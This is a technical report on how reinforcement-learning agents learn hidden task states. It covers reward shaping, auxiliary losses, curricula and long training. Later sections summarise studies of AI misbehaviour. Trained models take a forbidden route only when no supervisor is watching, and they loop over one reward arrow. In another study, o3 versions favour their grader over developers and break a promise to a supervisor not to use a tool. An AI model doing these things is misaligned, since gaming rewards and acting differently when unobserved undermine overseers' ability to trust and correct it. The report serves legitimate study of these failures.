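Five of the seven logs produced two-state machines in which a process reaches a point and stays there. In the other two, a late event decides the outcome. These machines are much simpler than most of the random automata, which had at least three states, and the reconstruction may have left out complications of the original processes. If the logs had been as hard as the non-permutation automata in the random sample, the chance of finding no perception gap in any of the seven would have been about 3%. Ordinary workflows may well be easier than random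 automata, but seven logs are too few to show how often a workflow contains a hard counter.

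## Which changes to reward, observations and environment help

On the hard counters, the network could store the state, but a reward at the end of the episode was not enough for it to learn to do so. To make up for this, Allchin tried adding rewards during the episode, labels for the hidden state, observations that partly reveal it, and an action that leaves it unchanged. Some of these require knowing the answer in advance, so they are useful mainly as experiments.

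### Reward at every step

Potential-based shaping adds a reward for each move. The designer picks a potential, Φ, which gives every state a score, and the added reward is

F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(state),

where γ is the discount. A move to a better state earns a bonus and a move to a worse one earns a penalty.

The method, which Allchin takes from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, doesn't change which policy is best. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses and penalties add up to

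γ^T × Φ(final state) − Φ(first state),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent can't affect the first state. If all final states have a potential of zero, every policy gets the same total and the ranking of policies stays as it was. If the final potential is 1 for success and 0 for failure, shaping only makes success worth more, which doesn't change the ranking either. A plain bonus for reaching good states has no such guarantee, since an agent could collect it repeatedly by leaving a good state and coming back.

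Allchin used the best achievable chance of success as the potential. Suppose the remainder in mod_3 is 1 with two steps left, where the potential is 0.56. Playing 1 leads to remainder 0, where the potential is 0.75, so F is 0.99 × 0.75 − 0.56 = 0.18. Playing 0 leads to remainder 2, where the agent has already lost, so F is −0.56. At remainder 2 the signs are reversed, and 0 earns the bonus. The agent gets this feedback immediately, before later random symbols can obscure the effect of its choice. It can't tell which symbol will earn the bonus without knowing the remainder.

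With shaping, the probe gap reached 0.30 on parity and 0.35 on mod_3, averaged over five seeds. The best figure on parity without shaping was 0.20. On mod_3, PPO with broadcast credit had already reached 0.34 without shaping, so shaping made no visible difference there.

It isn't obvious why shaping should help on parity. Even and odd are both worth exactly 0.75 until the last symbol, so a potential based on these exact values would treat every earlier move alike. A potential that always scored even above odd would reward each useful symbol immediately. Allchin's formula fits this second kind, because its potential depends only on the state and not on the time left. If Allchin used the exact values instead, the improvement must have another cause. It could be batch size, since Allchin's standard setting of 64 episodes per update is twice the number in the two-by-two experiment.

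Nobody has the exact values outside the laboratory, but any choice of potential preserves the ranking of policies. A designer can therefore use a rough measure of progress, such as the number of stages completed in a workflow. However, a potential can help an agent learn the hidden state only if the potential depends on that state, so for parity the designer must already know the rule.

### Labels for the hidden state

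A state-prediction loss gives the network a second output, trained to predict the true state at every step. The loss is −log of the probability this output assigned to the true state, and training adds it to the usual reinforcement-learning loss. The network therefore gets a correct label at each step, regardless of how later symbols affect the reward.

This change brought the probe gap to 0.28 on parity and 0.36 on mod_3, and raised reward by up to 0.43 on the larger counters.

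The parity figures of 0.28 and 0.30 may represent nearly complete knowledge of the state, although the same network can reach a gap of about 0.46 when it learns from labelled random play, where even and odd are about equally common. An agent that plays parity well keeps the count even about 75% of the time, so even a perfect probe would have a gap of only about 0.25, as on mod_2.

Allchin treats the loss as an upper bound rather than a method to deploy, because it needs the true state throughout training. But a simulator can often provide that state, and the finished agent doesn't need it, so the method is practical for agents trained in such a simulator.

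### Critics that see the state

A simulator can also give the true state to the critic alone. The actor still works from ordinary observations, and the critic is not needed after training. This is common in robotics, where simulators track the position of every object.

A critic that sees the state can assign credit to an action as soon as the action changes the state. In mod_3, such a critic can learn that remainder 2 with one step left always fails, so the action that led there gets a negative advantage immediately.

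A critic that sees the count still predicts the return under the current policy, not the best one. On parity under random play, seeing the count doesn't change an accurate critic's predictions until the last symbol, so it can't help until the policy has begun to respond to the count. On the other counters, it can make the credit for early actions less noisy, but it can't make those actions affect the return more than they do under the current policy. Allchin did not test such a critic, and it might still help PPO on the larger counters, where the agents learn something from reward alone.

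### Observations that partly reveal the state

Allchin also tried prediction losses that need no labels, including one that trained the network to predict the symbol emitted at the current step. On parity and mod_3, this loss did not help and sometimes lowered the reward. This is unsurprising because the environment's symbols are random, and the agent's own symbols reflect the state only if its policy already uses the state.

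Allchin then changed the observations by adding one symbol at each step. With probability β, this symbol identifies the state the agent has just reached; otherwise it is random noise. The prediction loss trains the network to predict this symbol before it appears.

On the five-state counter mod_5 with β = 0.1, the extra symbol names the right state about 28% of the time (10% by design and 18% by chance), so the agent can't simply copy it. Knowing the state only slightly lowers the best achievable average loss for predicting the symbol, from 1.609 to 1.591. But this small incentive to track the state is present at every step, and later random symbols don't weaken it.

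The table shows Allchin's results for mod_5, with standard deviations over seeds.

| Version of mod_5 | Seeds | Normalised reward | Probe gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3 | 0.50 ± 0.22 | 0.17 ± 0.16 |
| Extra symbol is always noise, with prediction loss | 3 | 0.50 ± 0.24 | 0.14 ± 0.16 |
| Extra symbol reveals the state 10% of the time, no prediction loss | 5 | 0.90 ± 0.07 | 0.38 ± 0.02 |
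| Extra symbol reveals the state 10% of the time, with prediction loss | 5 | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 0.47 ± 0.02 |
| Hold action | 3 | 0.89 ± 0.09 | 0.27 ± 0.04 |

Most of the improvement came from the observations. Adding the prediction loss raised the reward by only 0.03, which is within the variation between seeds, and the probe gap by 0.09. The loss made more difference on streams of 65 to 128 symbols, where the reward was 0.80 ± 0.14 with it and 0.61 ± 0.03 without it. Perhaps an agent trained on reward alone needs only a count that is good enough at the training lengths, while the prediction loss penalises every error.

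The lowest non-zero β that Allchin tested was 0.1, so even rarer hints might be enough. The agents also kept the extra symbol during testing, so the results don't show how they would perform without it.

This is the most practical of Allchin's remedies because the prediction loss needs no labels and many real systems already give partial information about their state. For example, a software tool might occasionally return a status message. If a system gives no such information, someone who knows its state has to add a channel that provides it.

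### A hold action

Adding a hold action (an extra symbol that leaves the state unchanged) to mod_5 raised the reward from 0.50 to 0.89. But the 0.50 baseline comes from three seeds, and Allchin's five-seed estimate for the same task is 0.72, so the true gain could be less than half as large. The probe gap rose to 0.27, far below the 0.47 that agents reached with the extra observations and the prediction loss.

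Backward induction gives a best success rate of about 0.55 on long episodes whether or not the agent has a hold of its own. A hold lets the agent keep the counter at remainder 0, but the agent can already do that by playing 0, since doubling 0 and adding 0 gives 0.

The best achievable success rate rises to about 0.62 because the environment now draws the hold as well. A random symbol therefore moves the counter off remainder 0 a third of the time, down from half. The rise in the success rate matches the increase in control leverage that Allchin reports, from 0.43 to 0.52.

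The hold also lets early actions keep their influence for longer. Under random play, the spread in the chance of success after one, two and three random symbols is 0.67, 0.44 and 0.30 with the hold, compared with 0.50, 0.25 and 0.125 without it. The hold therefore weakens the credit bottleneck but doesn't remove it.

Designers can often add a "do nothing" action to a real workflow. But if the calculation above is right, that alone may not help much, because the benefit on mod_5 came from the environment disturbing the state less often, which designers may not be able to control.

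### Variety in the training levels

All the changes so far give the agent more information about a state it failed to learn. Varied training levels address a different problem, in which the agent succeeds in training by following a proxy, something that usually accompanies the goal. Random actions worked similarly in the icy maze, where they kept PPO responsive to the signal by making location a less reliable proxy for colour.

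Langosco and colleagues tested this on CoinRun by placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. The larger that share, the less often the agents later ran past the coin to the end of the level. They found the same kind of failure in a maze game where the goal, a piece of cheese, was always in the top right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the agents still headed for the corner.

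In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line whose position varied, so going to a fixed place no longer worked. When the trained agents were then offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, they generally went for the gem. Varying the training environment removes only the proxies that it separates from the goal. Here, varying the position ruled out a rule based on location, but the line's colour and shape still always appeared together.

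Training levels that separate the goal from the proxy might not be enough if they are rare. Suppose they make up a share α of all levels, and an agent that follows the proxy fails on them and succeeds on the rest. Its average reward is 1 − α. If α is 0.02, the agent earns 0.98, and learning to pursue the goal would add only 0.02. Training that stops within 2% of the optimum could therefore leave the proxy in place.

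### Choosing levels by regret

Regret is the best achievable return on a level minus the return the agent gets. The proxy-following agent has a regret of 0 on ordinary levels and 1 on levels that separate the goal from the proxy. A trainer who favours levels with high regret will therefore show the agent the separating levels much more often. If they make up half of training instead of 2%, the proxy-following agent earns an average of 0.5, and the benefit of pursuing the goal instead is 25 times as large.

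This also changes what counts as good performance. An agent that follows the proxy gets a higher average reward the rarer the exceptions are, but its largest regret on any level stays at 1. An agent whose regret is small on every level therefore can't be following the proxy. This guarantee covers only levels that the generator can produce, so choosing by regret won't help if every possible CoinRun level puts the coin at the end.

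Trainers have to estimate regret because they rarely know the best possible return. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* develops methods that store levels with high estimated regret and replay them. One of its estimates compares the agent's highest return so far on a level with the critic's prediction. An agent that has never reached the coin on a level has no high return there, so this estimate can miss the levels that should be replayed.

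Choosing episodes by regret would also do little for a perception gap like the one on parity. An agent playing at random succeeds half the time, and the best possible rate is 0.75 at every episode length, so its regret is always 0.25. An early action is most likely to affect the outcome in short episodes, but choosing by regret would not favour them.

### When variety favours a more general strategy

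Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with total compute held fixed, favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, where a model reasons about what will be rewarded and acts on that.

A fixed compute budget limits how much practice each rule gets. If an agent trains for 10,000 episodes in a single environment, it can practise a rule that works only there in all 10,000. If the episodes are split evenly across 100 environments, it can practise each such rule in at most 100, but it can still improve a strategy that works everywhere in all 10,000. The narrow rules may therefore never become good enough to compete with the general strategy.

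*Physics of RL* explores a similar idea in a toy model. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and with enough practice both approaches can reach perfect performance. Let p be the probability of the reward-seeking approach, and let s and d be the success rates with and without it. The expected reward is p × s + (1 − p) × d, and its gradient with respect to the log-odds of p is

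p × (1 − p) × (s − d).

If reward-seeking starts at p = 0.01 and succeeds 20 percentage points more often than the direct approach, the gradient is only about 0.002, compared with 0.05 at p = 0.5. Reward-seeking therefore spreads slowly at first. The direct approach also improves with practice, so its success rate d may catch up with s before reward-seeking takes over. Once s − d reaches zero, training no longer favours reward-seeking.

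Adding environments changes the outcome if practice in one carries over to others. In the toy model, a set of similar environments behaves like a single environment with faster learning, and the speed-up grows with the number of environments. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to prevail. This relationship is roughly a straight line on log-log axes.

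This result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and that it transfers between environments at least as well as the direct skills do. The model also leaves out any benefit that one kind of skill might have for the other and any penalty for the extra reasoning. *Physics of RL* presents the link between variety and reward-seeking as a hypothesis and proposes testing it on small language models in which researchers can set these quantities.

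The general strategy that wins doesn't have to be reward-seeking. In CoinRun, "go to the coin" is more general than "run to the right", and it is what the designers wanted. But as long as the reward is correct, varied levels can't make reward-seeking score worse than pursuing the goal, because an agent that pursues the coin and one that pursues whatever earns reward do equally well on every level. If the reward is sometimes wrong, the two agents behave differently, but then training favours the one that follows the reward.

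A reward-seeker isn't necessarily using a reward shortcut in this report's sense. On the parity task, it would still have to track the count to earn the best reward. Its behaviour becomes a concern when the reward and the intended goal differ.

Evidence on whether training produces reward-seeking is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that their grader rewarded one behaviour and that their users or developers wanted another. Later versions leaned more towards what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to repeat this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both experiments compared earlier and later versions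 of a model, so they don't directly test whether varied training causes reward-seeking.

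## What longer training does

The remedies in the previous section all change the task or give the agent more information. Another option is to keep the task the same and train for longer. Some agents then learn the hidden state late in training, while others still play at random level after the longest training anyone has tried. Longer training can also undo progress. An agent may find a good policy and then lose it, or its network may lose the ability to learn.

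### A2C with five times the budget

To test whether A2C had stopped too soon in the two-by-two experiment, Allchin trained ten seeds on each task for 30,000 updates instead of 6,000.

| Task | Random play | Reward, 6,000 updates | Reward, 30,000 updates | Probe gap, 6,000 updates | Probe gap, 30,000 updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mod_3 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Parity | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

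On mod_3, the agents escaped the reward shortcut. Their probe gap came close to the 0.36 of agents that also learned from state labels, so A2C failed earlier on this task because its training budget was too small. The averages don't show whether each agent improved gradually. If ten agents jump from random play to near-optimal play at different times, their average still rises smoothly.

The long run may differ from the short run in learning rate as well as length. Allchin's standard settings lower the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00003 along a cosine curve. If that curve stretches to fit the length of the run, the long run's learning rate after 6,000 updates is still about 0.00027, nine times the short run's final rate. Some of the benefit could therefore come from the higher learning rate rather than the extra updates.

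On parity, the extra updates made no difference. If one of the ten agents had fully escaped, the average reward would have risen to about 0.70, so apparently none did. Ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a chance of escape as high as 26% per run, and an even longer run might do better. PPO made some progress on parity with only 6,000 updates, so the reward contains enough information to learn something. Allchin therefore describes A2C as stuck under the budgets tested, not as incapable of learning the task.

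### Escapes that did not last

Allchin also ran the seven-state counter on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model. The model read each episode as a log of tool outputs, with arbitrary words in place of 0 and 1 so that it could not recognise a familiar counting problem. It answered with a single token and wrote no reasoning, so it had to keep any count in its activations. PPO trained an adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, for 300 iterations, using only the reward at the end of each episode.

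The settings were the same as in the earlier example of shortcuts on this counter, with eight-symbol episodes. Random play earns 0.18 of the optimum, and policies that see only the last one, two or four symbols can earn at most 0.71, 0.76 and 0.96.

All six seeds spent part of training on a plateau between 0.47 and 0.68. Five then rose to peaks between 0.95 and 1.05, where readings above 1 reflect sampling error. Four of those five later fell to 0.13, below random play, and the other returned to the plateau. The sixth seed never rose above the plateau.

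For three of the seeds, labelled A to C here, Allchin saved the adapter every 15 iterations, then retested and probed some of the saved versions. The probe accuracy below is an average over the seven states, so that common states don't dominate it. Guessing would score between 0.14 and 0.20.

| Seed | Iteration | Stage | Reward when retested | Probe accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | Before training | 0.21 | 0.87 |
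| A | 135 | Plateau | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| A | 225 | Collapsed | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| B | 105 | Plateau | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| B | 240 | Plateau | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| B | 285 | Peak | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| B | 300 | Collapsed | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| C | 135 | Plateau | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| C | 195 | Peak | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| C | 210 | Peak | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| C | 225 | Peak | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| C | 300 | Plateau | 0.50 | 0.57 |

When retested, the peak policies earned between 0.86 and 0.96, which is more than an agent can earn by remembering two symbols but not more than it can earn by remembering four. Reward alone therefore can't show that these agents tracked the remainder. The perfect probe reading for seed C at iteration 195 is better evidence, although the reading dropped to 0.46 only 15 iterations later while reward stayed high.

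By direct calculation, a policy that always plays 0 earns 0.56 of the optimum, which is in the middle of the plateau. One that always plays 1 earns 0.06, exactly what both collapsed policies earned when retested. The agents may therefore have learned to repeat 0, briefly found something better, and ended up repeating 1. Their actions would confirm or rule this out, but Allchin doesn't report them.

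The probe could still decode the state after a collapse, so an agent can lose a good policy without losing the information behind it. In this report's terms, the collapsed agents had a planning gap. Only seed B shows this after an escape, because seed A had never reached a peak. For seed B, a nonlinear probe on the last symbol of the log reached 0.90.

If the collapsed agents did repeat 1, a probe could also have partly inferred the state from the number of steps taken, because a run of 1s takes the remainder through a fixed cycle of 0, 1 and 3. Averaging over states limits this effect, since the other four remainders count equally. The probe scores are also noisy. For seed A's collapsed adapter, a linear probe on the last symbol scored 0.80 and a nonlinear one only 0.21, although the nonlinear probe should be able to learn nearly anything the linear one can.

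Qwen2.5 already represented much of the state before any reinforcement learning, as the first row of the table shows, whereas the GRU agents started from random weights and had to build that representation from reward. This difference is probably why Allchin found no language model that earned high reward while the probe stayed at chance. The untrained language model represented less of the state in longer episodes. On mod_5, a probe of the untrained 3B model was 0.61 accurate with eight symbols, compared with 0.20 for guessing, but only 0.09 above guessing with 24 symbols. No algorithm that Allchin tried raised the reward at lengths where the probe started near chance.

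### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Long training can also damage an agent's networks. As the policy changes, the agent visits new situations and the critic has new returns to predict, so the policy and critic networks must keep fitting new data. Many networks gradually get worse at this, a problem known as loss of plasticity. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) studied it in PPO agents trained on six Atari games and four simulated walking and running tasks.

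They tracked feature rank and capacity loss. Feature rank is the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the last hidden layer's activations, and a low rank means the network responds similarly to different situations. To measure capacity loss, they copied the network at intervals, trained each copy to imitate a randomly initialised network, and measured the remaining error after a fixed amount of training.

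In Moalla and colleagues' experiments, feature rank declined in five of the six Atari games, and performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the four movement tasks. Making more passes over each batch made the collapse happen sooner, but in longer runs it happened at every number of passes they tried. In a collapsed network, most neurons in the last hidden layer output zero for every input. The agent then chose among its actions almost uniformly at random, whatever it saw, and the network could no longer learn well enough to recover.

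PPO's clipping is supposed to prevent such large changes, but it applies to each situation separately. Suppose the last layer has only one working neuron, whose activation is 1 in situation x and 2 in situation y. Two actions each start with a probability of 0.5, and the batch favours the first action in both situations. Clipping removes the incentive to raise that action's probability beyond 0.6 in either situation. Situation y reaches this limit first, but updates for x continue to change the same weights. By the time the probability in x reaches 0.6, the probability in y is 0.69. When many neurons are active, an update for one situation has less effect on the others. Clipping becomes less effective as feature rank falls, which allows further damage.

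Moalla and colleagues penalised the squared change in the inputs to the last hidden layer's neurons while the agent learned from a batch. This prevented the collapse in two Atari games, Phoenix and NameThisGame, which supports their view that the decline in the representation contributes to the loss of performance.

The collapse of the Qwen2.5 agents looks different. They earned 0.06 on the counter, whereas uniformly random choices would have earned 0.18, and a probe could have decoded little from a layer of inactive neurons. The agents more likely committed to the wrong action. PPO's loss of the colour signal in the icy maze differed from both collapses because the agent's training reward stayed high. Moalla and colleagues tested neither recurrent networks nor transformers, so it is unknown whether a GRU that had learned one of Allchin's counters would eventually lose it through loss of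 plasticity.

### Why learning can come suddenly and late

An agent that has made no visible progress may still be learning. The best-known example of late learning is grokking, in which a network reaches 100% accuracy on its training data early but does comparably well on test data only much later. A2C's late escape on mod_3 is not grokking in this sense, because its training reward also stayed low for a long time.

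In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied a closer case by training networks on strings of n random bits, each labelled with the parity of k of its bits. The network had to discover which bits mattered. With 3 relevant bits out of 50, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped abruptly to zero.

Barak and colleagues found evidence that networks make gradual progress during the plateau, rather than searching at random until they find the right bits. A random search would succeed early in some runs, but they saw no early successes in a million runs. Networks that started from the same weights also tended to succeed at similar times, even when they trained on different random examples. The weights moved steadily throughout the plateau, in a way that distinguished these runs from training on pure noise.

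A simplified network shows how steady progress can produce a sudden result. It splits the input into k groups with one relevant bit each, computes a weighted sum for each group, and multiplies the sums together. The relevant weights all start at the same value, w, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. For k = 3,

dw/dt = w².

The weight w starts at 1 and takes 0.5 units of time to reach 2, another 0.4 to reach 10, and only 0.09 more to reach 100. The weights on irrelevant bits don't change, but there are so many of them that the network's answers stay close to chance until w is large enough to stand out. Barak and colleagues proved that, as the groups get larger, this network spends almost all of its training time with an error of at least 49%.

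The result doesn't show that A2C was making hidden progress on parity. Barak and colleagues gave every example a correct label, and only a few bits mattered. In Allchin's task every symbol matters, and the number of training steps needed grows very quickly with the number of relevant bits. A linear state probe might also miss this kind of progress. A more direct test would be to compare how A2C's weights move on parity with how they move under random rewards, though a GRU might need a different measure.

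*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, by Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), offers a more general explanation for plateaus. Their theory treats learning as a trade-off between regret and complexity. A policy is simple, in their sense, if many nearby settings of the network's weights perform almost as well. With little data, a simple policy can win despite its higher regret, and with enough data the better policy takes over. If G is regret and λ is complexity, the switch from policy 1 to the better but more complex policy 2 comes after n episodes, where

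n / log n = (λ₂ − λ₁) / (G₁ − G₂).

Suppose the complexities differ by 200. The switch comes at about 43,000 episodes if the simple policy has 0.05 more regret, and at about 250,000 if it has only 0.01 more. A shortcut that earns nearly as much as the best policy should therefore last much longer.

Elliott and colleagues tested the idea in a grid where a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. In one set of runs, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random location in the rest. The agents first moved up or left with equal probability, regardless of the cheese. They then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on a shortest route. Finally they went straight to the cheese. Regret dropped sharply at each change, and the average complexity estimate rose from 28 to 126 to 329. Stopping training in the first or second stage would have produced an agent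 that favoured the corner over the cheese.

Longer training could help here only because the cheese was sometimes away from the corner. The mouse also sees the whole grid, so it never has to remember anything.

The equation describes an idealised learner that weighs all possible policies. Nobody has proved that gradient training follows it, and Elliott and colleagues use it only to predict the general pattern. The main theorem also assumes that no episode can earn more than the best expected return. On parity, the best expected return is 0.75 but a lucky episode earns 1, so the theorem doesn't cover Allchin's tasks, though agents trained on them might still learn in stages.

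Training on tasks of mixed length can also lead to late learning. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning in which a program can check the model's final answer. At first, the model solves long problems only by lucky guesses, which teach it almost nothing. Meanwhile, training on short problems keeps improving the network's internal features, even after the model solves them reliably. The paper proves that reward on problems of the next length can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. Allchin's training episodes also varied in length, so short episodes might have prepared A2C for long ones on mod_3. Nobody has tested this by training on long episodes alone.

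Large language models show similar curves. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B went through the same sequence as the Qwen2.5 agents on the counter. Its performance on a set of program-writing puzzles stayed flat for a long time, improved abruptly, levelled off, and eventually collapsed with further training. The paper recommends stopping early, or stabilising training, once the model has found a solution.

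Delayed generalisation also occurs in ordinary language-model training, which uses no rewards. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tracked five grammatical rules and found that models generalised each one only some time after encountering the relevant phrases. Most of the change they measured in the models' internal representations happened during that delay.

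Some apparent jumps come from the choice of measurement. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that grokking often looks less striking on a plot of loss than on a plot of accuracy. Suppose a task requires eight correct choices in a row. If the chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the success rate goes from 0.4% to 43%, and most of the increase comes near the end. A reward at the end of an episode can make improvement look more sudden in the same way.

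Noise can also affect how long a shortcut lasts. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained image classifiers on coloured digits, where colour was an easy but unreliable clue to the category. The networks learned the colour first and relied on the digit's shape only later. Random noise in the images increased their reliance on colour, while smaller batches, which make the updates noisier, reduced it. On mod_3, by contrast, PPO did better with larger batches. In reinforcement learning, a small batch also means less evidence about which actions earned the reward, so the benefit of small batches may not carry over.

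### When the reward itself favours the shortcut

More training can't be expected to remove a shortcut that the reward favours. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* using text versions they made of AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games from 2017. In some of the games, the agent learns from an observed reward while the researchers record a second, hidden reward that reflects what they actually want. The hidden element is the researchers' score rather than a fact about the task's progress.

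The experiments used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. GRPO has no critic. It samples several attempts at the same episode, four here, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Before training, the models scored badly on both rewards, and there was no comparable gap between the two scores.

In Absent Supervisor, a short route to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The observed reward includes the penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, whereas the hidden reward always includes the penalty. Models of all sizes learned to take the short route. After training, two of the three 7B seeds had an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The 14B model reached about 40 and 25. The larger model earned more of both rewards, but the gap between them was still about 15.

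In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps and earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction. The 7B and 14B models learned to step back and forth over one arrow, which gave them an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. Completing laps would have earned a hidden reward of about 50.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute these failures to poor exploration. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy at once, and GRPO reinforced it before they had tried anything else. None of the following changes prevented this:

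- GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that gives credit for individual steps, led to the same policies.
- Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut.
- A longer history, with ten past steps in place of two, made no difference.
- A small bonus for randomness had no effect on the exploits, and one ten times larger made the model's output incoherent.

The exploration account is incomplete, because in Absent Supervisor the short route earns the most observed reward when nobody is watching. An agent that had tried both routes would still learn to take it. Boat Race is less clear. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, completed laps without training on the game. It earned a hidden reward of 48 but an observed reward of only 24, barely above the 22 that the trained models earned by stepping back and forth. If the episodes are comparable, the observed reward gives an agent very little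 reason to prefer laps.

Exploration is a better explanation in Island Navigation, where the observed reward matches what the researchers want. The agent loses a point for each step, and the episode ends if it falls into the water. The smaller models learned to head for the water because dying quickly lost them fewer points than wandering without finding the goal. One 14B seed learned to reach the goal. Training improved models of every size in Distributional Shift, another game with a correct reward, where the agent has to reach its goal even when obstacles have moved.

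The failures in Absent Supervisor and Boat Race differ from the one on parity in two ways. First, the grid is fully visible, so the agent doesn't need to track a hidden task state to behave as intended. Second, the observed reward gives the agent little or no reason to abandon the exploit, whereas on parity an agent that tracked the count even slightly better, and used it, would earn more reward. Longer training can therefore help on parity if the learning signal is strong enough, but in Absent Supervisor a better optimiser would only make the agent take the forbidden route more reliably.

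### Reward-seeking over a long training run

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might hack its reward by learning to skip difficult software tests, yet not be seeking reward because it has no notion of a grader.

To tell a reward-seeker from a well-aligned model, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and company leaders who preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader prefers, its behaviour depends on what it believes about the grader. Describing only the grader's preference wouldn't be enough, because a model might infer that users share it.

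The test covered four versions of o3 from a run without safety training. The trend towards favouring the grader held on average across 14 coding evaluations, whether the documents set the grader against users, company leaders or European law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the results changed much less over training, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents. The increase in favouring the grader was clear in two of the four main evaluations and uncertain in the other two.

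A second test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards task completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap in how often the model broke its promise under the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points in the early version to 78 in the late version. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader valued task completion changed little. Learning that the grader valued honesty made it keep its promise in most cases. The early and late versions differed in a similar way on a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify a report.

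Reward-seeking also differs from failing to track a hidden task state, because a reward-seeker may represent everything it needs, including what its developers want, and still do what the grader rewards. More accurate state tracking wouldn't correct that. Longer training with an accurate grader wouldn't either, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader rewards loses no reward.

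The o3 results come from a single training run, and vigji looked for the same trend in Olmo 3 without finding it. Højmark and colleagues tested models that other researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards, measuring how much each model's coding style in short Python tasks shifted towards the grader's preference. Training on reward hacking increased the shift from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Reinforcement learning can evidently make a model more sensitive to its grader, but the effect varies greatly between models.

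## What early training results can show

Allchin revised the study several times in 2026 and misread A2C's results in two of the early versions. In version 1, dated 11 July, Allchin reported that the state probe stayed at chance and wrote that too little training was not the cause. Version 2, dated 15 July, included a run five times as long. A2C escaped on mod_3 in that run, so too little training had been the cause on that task. The longer run changed nothing on parity, and Allchin described the result as a stable shortcut that earned reward. Allchin did not recognise until a later revision that random play earns the same reward.

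The mistake in version 1 came from not comparing a second training budget, and the mistake in version 2 came from not comparing against random play. The random-play baseline would also have helped with version 1, because it shows that A2C had barely begun to learn mod_3. The probe's chance-level result therefore could not show what an agent would learn if training succeeded.

### Two baselines for a reward

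A scale that starts at random play makes the second mistake hard to repeat. Berseth (2026), in *Agentick*, uses one for a benchmark of 37 grid-world tasks:

score = (agent's return − random return) / (reference return − random return).

The reference is a hand-written program that plays nearly optimally on most tasks. On this scale, A2C's result on parity becomes about 0 and PPO's 0.80 becomes 0.40. A2C's eventual 0.95 on mod_3 becomes 0.90.

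An agent can beat random play without remembering anything, so researchers also need to compare its reward with that of the best policy that sees only the last symbol. On the seven-state counter, the Qwen2.5 agents' reward levelled off far above that of random play but below that of the best last-symbol policy, so it was not evidence of memory.

On parity, the two baselines are nearly equal. By direct calculation, the best policy that uses only the last symbol averages 0.68 over the training lengths, and random play averages 0.67. The copying rule, which also stores who moved last, averages about 0.70. PPO's averages of 0.79 and 0.80 are higher, but their confidence intervals are too wide to exclude any of the three lower averages.

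### More than one training budget

When a run fails, either the optimiser can't learn the task or it hasn't had enough time. A longer run can refute the first explanation, as one did on mod_3, but can't confirm it.

Comparing two optimisers at a single budget has a similar weakness, because it may measure only how fast they learn. A2C caught up with PPO's reward on mod_3 after more training, and sometimes the ranking reverses. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained language models on maths problems with automatically checked answers, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) in total. Runs with small batches did better early on, but runs with larger batches overtook them and levelled off higher. Models limited to 14,000 tokens per response also learned faster at first than models allowed 32,000,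 but then fell behind.

These runs used a constant learning rate after a short warm-up, so an intermediate point on a long run is a fair estimate of what a shorter run would achieve. When a schedule lowers the learning rate over the whole run, as Allchin's does, testing a shorter budget requires a separate run.

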